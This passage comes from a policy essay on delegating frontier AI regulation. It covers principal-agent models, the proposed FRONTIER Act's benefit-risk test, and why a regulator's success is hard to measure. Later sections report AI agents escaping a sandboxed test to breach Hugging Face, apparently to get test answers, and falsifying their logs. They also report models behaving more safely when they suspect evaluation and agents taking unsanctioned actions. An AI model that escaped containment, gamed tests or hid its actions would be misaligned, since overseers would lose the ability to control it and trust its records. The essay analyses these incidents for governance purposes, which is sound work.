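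With p = 0.6 and π = 0.8, the referendum scores 1.2, the politician 1.4 and the unaccountable official 1.6. On a familiar subject p might be 0.9, and the referendum would then score highest, at 1.8. The case for an unaccountable official is therefore strongest on subjects that voters know little about. Such an official is also more willing to make the effort to find out which action is right, because a politician who acts on unpopular information may lose the job.

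Officials have less reason to pander when voters are more likely to learn, before the election, whether the first decision was right. Let q be the probability that voters learn this. An official who knows that the unpopular action is right keeps the job with probability 1 − q by taking the popular action and q by taking the unpopular one. Pandering therefore adds δ(1 − 2q) to the official's expected value from staying in office but gives up a legacy worth 1. Officials can all pander only if δ(1 − 2q) is greater than 1.

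Once δq is greater than 1, even an official with the wrong preferences can gain by taking the right action, because the risk of exposure outweighs the legacy. Voters can then expect 1 + π, or 1.8 in the example, and do better with the politician than with the unaccountable official. If staying in office is worth three times as much as the preferred action (δ = 3), both thresholds fall at q = 1/3. At other values the thresholds may differ, and in some cases only some officials pander.

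Maskin and Tirole also conclude that elected officials should make the most important decisions. A bigger decision brings a bigger legacy, which can push δ below 1. The politician then stops pandering, and voters can use the decision to learn what kind of person they elected. In the example, the politician scores 1.63 and the unaccountable official 1.6. Unelected officials should also have narrower discretion, because voters cannot act on what they learn from those officials' choices. Unelected officials do better when the majority is likely to seriously harm a minority.

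These conclusions conflict for frontier AI. The subject is technical and feedback may be slow, which favours an unelected official. But an order to stop a dangerous model might be among the most important decisions a government makes, which favours an elected one.

### Why the models disagree about slow feedback

Maskin and Tirole list slow feedback among the conditions that favor an insulated official. But if slow feedback makes results noisier, Alesina and Tabellini's formulas imply that an insulated official loses the motive to work as the noise increases, and may work less than a politician would when it is high.

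The models disagree because they assume different motives. Alesina and Tabellini's bureaucrat has no interest in the policy itself and wants only to appear competent, so the reward for effort disappears when observers cannot infer ability from results. Maskin and Tirole's official wants to do what they think is right whether or not anyone finds out, so poor feedback does not weaken their motivation. It does make the politician's decisions worse, because voters can then judge them only by their popularity. In Alesina and Tabellini's model, voters never judge a decision by its popularity because they always see some result, however noisy.

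Delay and noise are also different problems. An official who cares about their place in history can work for a clear result that takes ten years to arrive, but a politician who faces an election in two years cannot wait that long. Alesina and Tabellini make a similar point about Alan Greenspan, who they were certain still cared about his reputation for monetary policy after he retired from the Federal Reserve. If results never become clear, even a patient official cannot build a reputation on them. AI risk probably involves both problems, since a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a regulator prevented one.

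Under Alesina and Tabellini's assumptions, an insulated AI regulator judged by the absence of disasters would make little effort, though a politician would hardly do better. Under Maskin and Tirole's, when feedback is slow, insulation beats a referendum or a pandering politician only if π is greater than p, meaning that officials are more likely to share the public's interests than the public is to guess the right answer. Much therefore depends on whom the government appoints. Researchers who accept lower pay to work on safety in government may well meet that test. Regulators who expect to move to OpenAI or Anthropic are closer to Alesina and Tabellini's bureaucrat, with the added problem that the people they need to impress work for the companies they regulate.

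Both models imply that measurement is valuable. Maskin and Tirole note that an independent evaluation body, such as the US General Accounting Office, can raise q, which improves elected officials' behaviour. They suggest that the evaluators should not face election themselves, because they might then pander too. Such a body resembles Alesina and Tabellini's watchdog. The argument supports having an independent body test frontier AI models and publish the results, even if ministers keep the decisions.

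### How much discretion to give

A legislature can also delegate part of a decision. In *Delegating Powers* (1999), David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran ask how much discretion it should give an agency that knows more than legislators do but has slightly different goals.

The outcome equals the policy plus a shock, which stands for whatever legislators could not foresee. The shock is equally likely to fall anywhere between −R and R, and only the agency sees it. The legislature wants an outcome of 0, and its loss is the square of the outcome. The agency wants an outcome of a, its bias, which lies between 0 and R. The law lets the agency move policy by at most d in either direction.

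When the cap is loose enough, the agency cancels the shock and adds its bias, so the legislature loses a². When the shock is too large for the cap, the agency moves policy as far as it can and part of the shock remains. For caps up to R − a, the average loss over all possible shocks is:

[(R − d)³/3 + d·a²] / R

Raising d lets the agency absorb more of the large shocks, which reduces the bracket at the rate (R − d)². It also lets the agency act more on its bias, which increases the bracket at the rate a². These rates are equal when R − d = a, so the best cap is d = R − a, and any discretion beyond that increases the loss.

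Suppose R = 10. If the agency's bias is 2, the best cap is 8, and the legislature's average loss is about 3.5, compared with 4 with no cap and 33.3 with no discretion. If the bias is 8, the best cap is only 2, and the average loss is 29.9, compared with 64 with no cap and 33.3 with no discretion. At this level of disagreement, an unlimited mandate is much worse than no discretion. R is large for frontier AI because legislators can foresee little about the next generation of models, which favors wide discretion. But the bias a may also be large, in either direction, because a regulator could be closer to the industry than the public is or more cautious than the public wants.

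The model also assumes that the agency learns the shock without effort. Bubb and Warren drop that assumption in *Optimal Agency Bias and Regulatory Review* and explain why presidents appoint agency heads with more extreme views than their own. These appointees shirk less when gathering information, and the president can have someone with views closer to his or her own review their decisions. A regulator who worries about AI more than the public does might therefore be a better choice than the formula suggests, if someone reviews the regulator's decisions.

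Montagnes and Wolton show that a fixed rule can beat delegation even to an unbiased agency, because firms invest less when they cannot predict what the agency will require. In Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet's model of a society split into two factions, narrow mandates are credible if bias comes from a commitment problem, but not if policymakers simply have different preferences. Much of the disagreement over AI may be about preferences, so narrow mandates may not be credible there.

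### What politicians choose to delegate

Most of these results concern what would be best for voters, but legislators decide what to delegate. Alesina and Tabellini (2005), in *Why Do Politicians Delegate?*, ask which tasks a politician would delegate. If voters are indifferent to risk, incumbents have a one-half chance of re-election whether or not they delegate a task, because voters know that a challenger would delegate the same tasks. Politicians therefore choose without regard to voters' welfare, delegating tasks that are mostly work and keeping those that bring them personal benefits.

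In this model, politicians always keep control of redistribution. Suppose three voters share the benefits of a policy and expect those benefits to total 12. None of them knows how a challenger would divide the total, so each expects 4. An incumbent can keep two voters' support by producing only 8, giving them 4 each and the third voter nothing. The incumbent wins more often with less effort, and so wants to keep the task.

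Voters who did not yet know which of the three they would be might prefer a bureaucrat with instructions to divide the cake equally. India provides a little evidence that this can work. It has two commissions that distribute money to its states, one independent and one that includes politicians, and the economist Stuti Khemani found that the independent commission's transfers fitted the aim of equity better. But if the mandate cannot define a fair division and the bureaucrat divides the cake arbitrarily, cautious voters would choose the politician, who at least gives two of the three a share. Tucker would reserve distributive choices for elected politicians to protect democracy, whereas politicians in this model keep those choices out of self-interest.

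Risky tasks, whose outcomes depend heavily on luck, are different. Voters who dislike risk prefer an incumbent whose ability they know to a challenger of unknown ability. Keeping a risky task makes the incumbent's ability harder to judge and so reduces this advantage. Delegating it avoids this loss, but the politician then has to work harder on the safe task, where voters can see clearly who is to blame. Fox and Jordan's *Delegation and accountability* similarly identifies conditions under which delegation gives politicians plausible deniability.

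Frontier AI regulation combines a risky task, preventing a catastrophe, with a partly redistributive one, deciding which companies may sell what, and where. Congress would be tempted to delegate the first, so that the regulator takes the blame for a catastrophe, and keep control of the benefits. That could look much like the division Tucker recommends, but Congress would be just as tempted if the mandate were vague and nobody could check the regulator's work. A vote in Congress to create an AI regulator would therefore be weak evidence that the task is suitable for delegation.

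## Can frontier AI safety be written into law as one clear goal?

One of Tucker's conditions is that a legislature must state the goal of any task it delegates. For frontier AI, the most detailed attempt in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. No section of the bill states its purpose. Obernolte gave three aims in his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026): to protect Americans from catastrophic risk, to give developers clear rules and to keep the United States the global leader in AI. He did not say which should take priority if they conflict.

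The closest thing to a goal in the bill is its definition of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer reaches an acceptable level when it has reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh it. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, praised the bill because it "sets one public standard". The definition is short and most voters would agree with it, but officials would have to make several more choices before they could apply it.

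### Who the bill covers

Larger developers would have more duties. Any company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents within 72 hours. If, over three years, the company has also taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, it would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for these plans, but each company would choose its own thresholds for when a model is dangerous.

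The benefit-risk test applies only to companies with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, private verifiers, who would need a government licence, must use the test when they assess these companies.

The bill defines catastrophic risk more precisely than it defines how much of that risk is acceptable. The term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

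### What the benefit-risk test leaves to officials

Suppose a verifier has to assess a model that will bring $5 billion of benefits over a year, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that it helps somebody kill 100,000 people. American transport officials value a life saved at roughly $13 million when deciding whether a safety measure is worth its cost. At that rate the catastrophe would cost $1.3 trillion, so its expected cost is $1.3 billion. The benefits are larger, so the model passes. A verifier would need figures like these for a real model, and the bill supplies none of them.

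The bill does not define "benefit", so somebody has to decide what counts as one. Benefits could include the company's profits, the time users save, faster medical research or a military advantage over China. Ordinary harms have no clear place in the calculation. If a model leads employers to discriminate against job applicants, that is not a catastrophic risk, so it counts only if the verifier subtracts it from the benefits. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports a related concern from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights.

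The verifier also needs a point of comparison, because existing models may already provide most of the $5 billion in benefits. If only $1 billion is new, the benefits no longer cover the expected loss. The bill partly sets a point of comparison for risks by excluding information that people can find in similar form elsewhere, unless the other source is another AI model. It has no similar rule for benefits.

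Deaths and financial damage also need a common unit. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk treats 50 casualties and $1 billion of damage as equally serious, which implies a value of $20 million per casualty, but the bill does not require verifiers to use that rate.

Officials would also have to decide how cautious to be. A 1% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 0.001% chance of a million deaths both come to ten expected deaths. The bill requires whoever applies the test to consider "the probability and magnitude" of the risks and benefits. An official could consider both and still either treat these two risks as equal or treat the risk of a million deaths as far worse.

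The answer is sensitive to each of these choices. The table changes one assumption at a time in the invented case.

| What the verifier assumes | Benefits | Weighted loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $5 billion | $1.3 billion | Passes |
| The chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100 | $5 billion | $13 billion | Fails |
| Only benefits beyond existing models count | $1 billion | $1.3 billion | Fails |
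| One large disaster is five times as bad as the same number of separate deaths | $5 billion | $6.5 billion | Fails |

Better evidence could settle the disagreement about probability. It could not settle the others, which concern what society should value.

The test may also be weaker than the public expects. Suppose a $50 million safeguard would halve the risk in the starting case, saving $650 million in expected losses. The model would pass without it, because the test requires only that benefits exceed risk, even if the company could cheaply make the model safer.

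### A different test for emergencies

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", without having to weigh the model's benefits. The bill defines the phrase as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Because this definition requires the risk, rather than the disaster, to be present or impending, a model could arguably qualify as soon as the risk became material, long before any disaster was close. A cautious Secretary could use that reading to stop a model that had passed the benefit-risk test, while one who wanted to avoid a fight with the industry could give "imminent" its everyday meaning and wait.

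The limits on this power are mostly procedural. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and the company can demand a hearing at which the Secretary must justify it. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. Congress gets a copy of every order within three days. Courts can review only final orders unless the company's claim is constitutional, and they can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. These procedures can expose a badly reasoned order, but they don't set how much risk the Secretary should accept.

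The bill leaves a gap between its ordinary test and its emergency power. A company that fails the benefit-risk test must report what it intends to do, but the bill sets no penalty for the failure itself and leaves the Under Secretary to write rules on when companies must take corrective action. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

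### One national standard or a minimum

As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate people who use AI, protect children and control their own purchases. Trahan's office named the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wants one national rule, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

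On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would let stricter state laws stand. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the revision would also widen the rules on reporting incidents. Developers would face new audits and disclosure duties covering recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build new models with little human involvement. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, but she had not released the full text by 29 November.

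The original bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. The bill lapses if it is not law by the time this Congress ends on 3 January. Ted Lieu, the co-author of the Kill Switch Act, is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would also leave stricter state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast.

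Trahan's revision needs a way to tell whether state or federal law is stricter. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide. The benefit-risk test makes that question harder to answer, because which law is stricter can depend on the model's benefits. Suppose a state told auditors to fail any model with more than a 1 in 500 yearly chance of the catastrophe in the invented case. A model with $5 billion of benefits passes the federal test up to a chance of about 1 in 260, so the state's rule is stricter. A model with $1 billion of benefits passes only up to 1 in 1,300, so the federal rule is stricter.

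### Definitions already in force

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, defines catastrophic risk almost the same way the FRONTIER Act does. The European Union's AI Act uses the much broader concept of systemic risk.

| | FRONTIER Act (proposed) | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | Same | "Significant impact" on the EU market, with no figure |
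| Kinds of harm | Help with weapons, including cyber weapons, that is not publicly available; unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes; evading control | "Expert-level assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; otherwise almost the same | Harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole |
| What the largest developers must achieve | Benefits that outweigh catastrophic risk | Compliance with a safety framework that each company writes | Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks |

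The American definitions are clear about which disasters count, but they do not set a safety goal for developers to meet. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its approach to catastrophic risk and lets the state penalise a developer that does not follow it. California therefore enforces a level of safety that each company has chosen for itself. This is reasonable for a transparency law, which does not ask officials to decide how much safety is enough.

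The EU definition is more complete, since it can cover harms to rights that kill no one, but it is much less clear. Two officials could disagree about whether a model that spreads political falsehoods has a significant impact on the European market, and the Act does not specify how far a company must reduce the risk. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 narrows the subject to four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. But it leaves companies to set their own criteria for when a risk is acceptable.

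### Three ways to write the goal

Congress could write a probability ceiling: "The regulator shall keep the yearly chance that frontier models contribute to an incident killing more than 1,000 people below 1 in 10,000." A voter can understand this and argue that the number is too high or too low. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced a similar goal, that a nearby resident's risk of sudden death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. Congress had asked only for "adequate protection" of the public, so the commissioners chose the number, whereas Tucker would want elected politicians to choose it.

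Congress would have to specify whether the ceiling applies to each model or to the whole industry. If it applied to each model, twenty models that each just met it would together produce a risk of about 1 in 500 a year. If it applied to the whole industry, the regulator would have to divide the permitted risk among companies, and existing companies might use it all before a new competitor arrived. A ceiling settles the conflict with innovation, because a model that breaches it cannot go ahead however useful it is. The conflict with national security is harder to settle, because the limit would bind American companies even if Chinese ones ignored it, unless Congress wrote an exception. The ceiling also omits smaller disasters and any loss of human control that kills nobody.

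A ban on named outcomes would be simpler: "No developer may release or use a frontier model that can help an untrained person build a weapon of mass destruction, attack computer systems without authorisation or evade human control." The related American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer introduced in November, would limit government reviews to named cyber and weapons capabilities, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

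The ban would still require officials to decide how much risk is acceptable. In the British test described earlier, agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, which would surely count as a failure, but a regulator would also have to decide whether a model that did so once in a million runs had failed. If even one were too many, no company could ever prove compliance. Tolerating some rate would turn the ban into a limit on probability, set by officials. A strict ban could also damage security, because the skills that let a model attack a computer system help defenders find its weaknesses.

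Food law shows how an absolute rule can become outdated. In 1958 Congress prohibited food additives that cause cancer in people or animals. Chemists later learned to detect tiny traces, so the rule covered risks that hardly anyone thought serious. In 1996 Congress replaced it for pesticide residues with a standard of "reasonable certainty" of no harm. Legislators could at least see what they were changing. A ban on specific AI outcomes would need similar revision and would miss any danger Congress had not thought of.

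The remaining option is a duty to balance: "The regulator shall ensure that the benefits of each frontier model outweigh its risks." This is close to the FRONTIER Act's test but covers all risks. Because any harm or benefit can count, it is the most complete of the three options and the least clear. It also leaves the regulator to resolve the conflicts with innovation, security and competition again for every model.

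Congress has asked a regulator to balance risk against cost before. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the EPA restrict chemicals that posed an "unreasonable risk", taking economic costs into account. In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of the EPA's ban on asbestos, partly because it found that the agency had not adequately weighed costs and alternatives. In 2016 Congress told the EPA to ignore cost when judging whether a chemical's risk was unreasonable, and to consider it only when deciding how to regulate the chemical. A similar separation would make the FRONTIER Act clearer, though Congress would still have to say what level of risk is unreasonable.

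### Do other regulators do any better?

Many regulators that the public accepts, such as those for broadcasting and energy, have vague mandates. The Food and Drug Administration approves medicines whose benefits outweigh their risks, which sounds much like the FRONTIER Act's test. If Congress can delegate that judgment to drug regulators, it seems it could delegate a similar one to an AI regulator.

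Tucker considers those mandates defective too, like the SEC's. If courts uphold them, that shows only that they are legal. He sees the number of vague mandates as a sign of how often legislators avoid hard choices. He is more tolerant of vagueness when an elected politician controls the agency, and the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would be a political appointee within the Commerce Department. The bill's wording is therefore a stronger argument against making an AI regulator independent than against creating one.

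His answer condemns a large part of American government that most citizens seem content to live with. But the comparison with existing regulators is also weaker than it looks. Drug regulators use trials to judge a medicine for a particular disease, and the patients who take the risk are mostly the ones who hope to benefit. Neither is true of a general-purpose model that could help a stranger build a weapon. Courts have also had decades to settle what the vague words in older regulators' mandates mean, and some of those mandates are tighter than people assume. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that the EPA may not consider cost when it sets national air quality standards, so in that respect Congress gave the agency less discretion than the FRONTIER Act would give an AI regulator.

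Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, defends flexibility for a different reason. He argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so Congress should not write detailed rules into a statute. That is a good reason to let officials choose the tests, but not to let them decide how many deaths a useful model may risk. In British monetary policy, too, officials choose the means but not the goal.

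Congress could write a clear goal for frontier AI by ranking its aims. The first would be to keep the yearly risk of a defined catastrophe below a stated number, and the second would be to restrict development as little as possible within that limit. Elected politicians could revise the number. The British committee of MPs in effect proposed this when it left the acceptable level of risk to ministers. The FRONTIER Act, SB 53 and the EU AI Act all leave the choice of that level to officials, verifiers or companies. Judged on this condition alone, frontier AI safety belongs in Tucker's middle column, among the policies that could meet his principles but do not yet.

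## Can anyone tell whether an AI safety regulator is succeeding?

Suppose Congress told a regulator to keep the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe below 1 in 10,000. Tucker's conditions would also require legislators to be able to check whether it had done so. Nobody publishes a monthly figure for catastrophic risk the way statisticians do for inflation. Legislators would have to infer the risk from events, but most years would pass without a catastrophe whether the regulator was doing well or badly.

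### What ten quiet years would show

Suppose a good regulator would hold the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a bad one would let it stay at 1%. If the yearly risk is p, the chance of n years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ. Over ten years, that chance is 99.0% under the good regulator and 90.4% under the bad one, so a quiet decade is only about 1.1 times as likely under the good one. A voter who began by thinking the two equally likely to be in charge should be 52% sure, after a quiet decade, that it was the good one.

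Statisticians usually rule out a given level of risk if it would produce a record as clean as the observed one less than 5% of the time. Ruling out a risk of 1% a year takes about 300 years without an event. Under a shortcut called the rule of three, the true rate is probably below 3/n after n trials without an event. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators apply this rule to side effects that never appear in a trial. If none of 1,500 patients has a stroke, the risk of stroke is probably below 1 in 500.

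| Yearly risk | Chance of ten quiet years | Quiet years needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | about 30 |
| 1% | 90% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 99% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% (the ceiling above) | 99.9% | about 30,000 |

Ten years without a catastrophe rule out only risks above about 26% a year. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which examines safety arguments for a particle collider, points out that such a figure is an upper bound, not an estimate, so the true risk could be zero. The article suggests asking whether we would be happy to go ahead if the risk were equal to the bound, and hardly anyone would accept a 26% yearly chance of catastrophe.

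Voters would learn more from a catastrophe, because one is ten times as likely in any year under the bad regulator. But that evidence would come too late, and it could lead them to dismiss the good regulator, who has a 1% chance of suffering a catastrophe within a decade. In Alesina and Tabellini's model, this kind of noise weakens an official's motive to work.

Researchers can misread small samples in the same way. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment with batches of 50 trials, in which failures occurred at random at rates as low as 1 in 10,000. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, none of the 30 batches contained a failure. The effect under study seemed to have vanished, but the formula predicts that 28 or 29 of the batches would contain no failures anyway.

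Even 300 years without a catastrophe would be useful evidence only if the risk stayed the same throughout, but AI companies replace their models every few months. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates that time horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019. A year without a catastrophe in 2026 would therefore mostly be evidence about models that will no longer be in use by 2028.

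A regulator could try to calculate the risk instead of waiting to observe it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, warn that the calculation may be wrong. Suppose a company calculates a yearly risk of 1 in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be 1%. The possible flaw adds 1 in 100,000 to the yearly risk, making the total about eleven times the company's figure.

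### Inspections and compliance

Legislators would therefore need other measures they could track from year to year. The easiest to obtain is a count of the regulator's inspections, but rewarding the regulator for inspections would invite the misdirected effort that Holmström and Milgrom described.

Enforcement figures are also hard to interpret. The EU's AI Office has not found a breach or imposed a penalty over the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. The companies may be obeying the law, the office's small evaluation unit may be unable to investigate everything, or the law may not apply. Hardwareluxx reports that specialists doubt the AI Act covers tests on a model that is not yet on the market, while a Commission official thinks the Act could apply if the model escaped and affected the EU market.

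Compliance with a developer's own safety framework is slightly closer to the goal, but the company produces most of the data. California's SB 53 lets each company write its own framework, so a company with a loose one can comply perfectly. Large developers must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page from the state's emergency services office.

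In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reports. Outside auditors could check whether companies follow their frameworks but could not make the frameworks comparable over time, and OpenAI is now rewriting its own safety rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

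*Affirmative safety* (2024) describes a stricter approach from high-stakes industries, where companies often have to show that risks are below an acceptable threshold. Applying it to AI would tie compliance to the regulator's goal, and the evidence would have to come largely from tests.

### Tests that models recognise

Companies, government institutes and nonprofits such as METR test models, and they can repeat a test thousands of times. If a safeguard survives 30,000 attacks, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. This bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, and real attackers look for methods the testers missed.

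Testers are also running out of tasks that the best models find hard. METR now warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". The suite has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, METR's 95% range ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR researcher David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", the newsletter Understanding AI reports. These tests measure what a model can do, not how well its safeguards work. But a regulator will struggle to decide how strong the safeguards need to be without knowing whether a model can complete five-hour tasks or 66-hour ones.

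The other difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Volkswagen once sold diesel cars whose software detected an emissions test and cut pollution only during it. An AI model could do something similar without anyone having programmed it to. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), including researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, write in *EvalDetectBench* that frontier models can often recognise evaluations. They warn that the results lose their validity if models then behave differently.

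The best evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test comes from an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, summarised in *The Evaluation Differential* (2026). A model took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about whether it was in a test, and fewer when they inserted such reasoning.

*SayDo* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that control simulated robots. Where the models' reasoning was visible, they appeared to suspect a test in 19% of the hazardous tasks that called for a single response. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of episodes when it suspected a test and 39% when it did not. A model with those rates that suspected a test half the time would act unsafely in about 32% of test episodes, compared with 39% if it never suspected one. Suspicion may not have caused DeepSeek's lower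 rate, because the tasks that look most like tests may also be the easiest to refuse.

A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave more safely. In one *SayDo* episode the model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test where the correct answer might be to refuse, then did the hazardous task anyway. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) concludes that detecting a test and behaving differently in it are only weakly linked, though it studied the effect on behaviour in depth in just one model. Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews evidence that some behave more safely even then.

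A regulator therefore cannot correct the results by a fixed amount. But because models usually seem to behave better when they recognize a test, a failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one. The unsanctioned actions in the AI Security Institute's July test are worrying even if some of the agents suspected a test.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Small incidents can show how a catastrophe might begin. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident as an event that caused or could have caused real harm, and calls it a near miss if the harm did not happen.

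In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Agents built on the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, so the incident was a near miss compared with the disasters that legislators want to prevent.

The incident provided information that a year without one could not have provided. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June and that staff decided the test could continue. The company also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around their restrictions. OpenAI can fix both problems, and a regulator could check a year later whether it had.

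Anthropic later searched more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three break-ins, or about one in every 47,000 runs. A regulator could track that rate from year to year, but it depends on what reviewers look for. In October Anthropic disclosed other unintended actions by its models, including one model's filing of 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

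Most of these facts reached the public because a company chose to release them or a victim noticed. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An OpenAI agent also got into an Australian government health statistics site in June. OpenAI discovered this in August and told Australia on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*.

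Mandatory reporting laws did not capture the Hugging Face incident, which a California official said "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires that a model deceived its developer, outside a test designed to elicit deception, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI did notify the EU, but Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that future incidents may escape the European rules as well.

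An official count of zero incidents can therefore mean very little. *Missing data as data* uses the example of burglary. If 99% of a city's residents respond to a survey and none report a burglary, burglary is probably rare, but that conclusion is much less certain if only 10% respond. To use incident counts, a regulator needs to know what share of model activity anyone has checked for incidents.

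Reported incidents can rise even when a regulator is succeeding. Suppose a regulator cuts the number of serious incidents from 100 a year to 50, while better monitoring raises the share that companies detect and report from 20% to 60%. Reports rise from 20 to 30, and a legislator who looked only at reports would conclude that the regulator was failing.

Outside investigation would help legislators interpret the numbers. OpenAI let METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigate the July incident, but it limited them to an 18-day period, although it had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that they also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been or how well it had responded. A regulator's critics would most want answers to those questions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports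 that METR has since listed the access a thorough investigation would need, including complete records of the agents' actions, interviews with staff and the ability to rerun the models.

The agents had also falsified parts of their activity logs. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If later models hide their actions better, near misses would seem rarer and the regulator would appear to be succeeding.

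### Counting the harm

Actual harm is the measure closest to what the regulator is supposed to prevent. Victims, police and insurers produce the data, so the regulator and the companies have less control over it. But catastrophes are too rare to count, and smaller, countable harms may have different causes. The jump in AI-assisted cyberattacks that Andy Burnham reported could reflect criminals using ordinary models, and it is weak evidence about the risk that a future model helps someone make a biological weapon.

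Victims may not know that an AI agent was responsible, or whose it was. The research lab Transluce found that agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website in May and June, but it could not confidently link the attempts to OpenAI, according to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). A regulator may also have no power over the developer. It would be wrong to blame an American agency for harm done with a foreign model that anyone can download, or to credit it when foreign developers are careful.

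### The comparison with aviation

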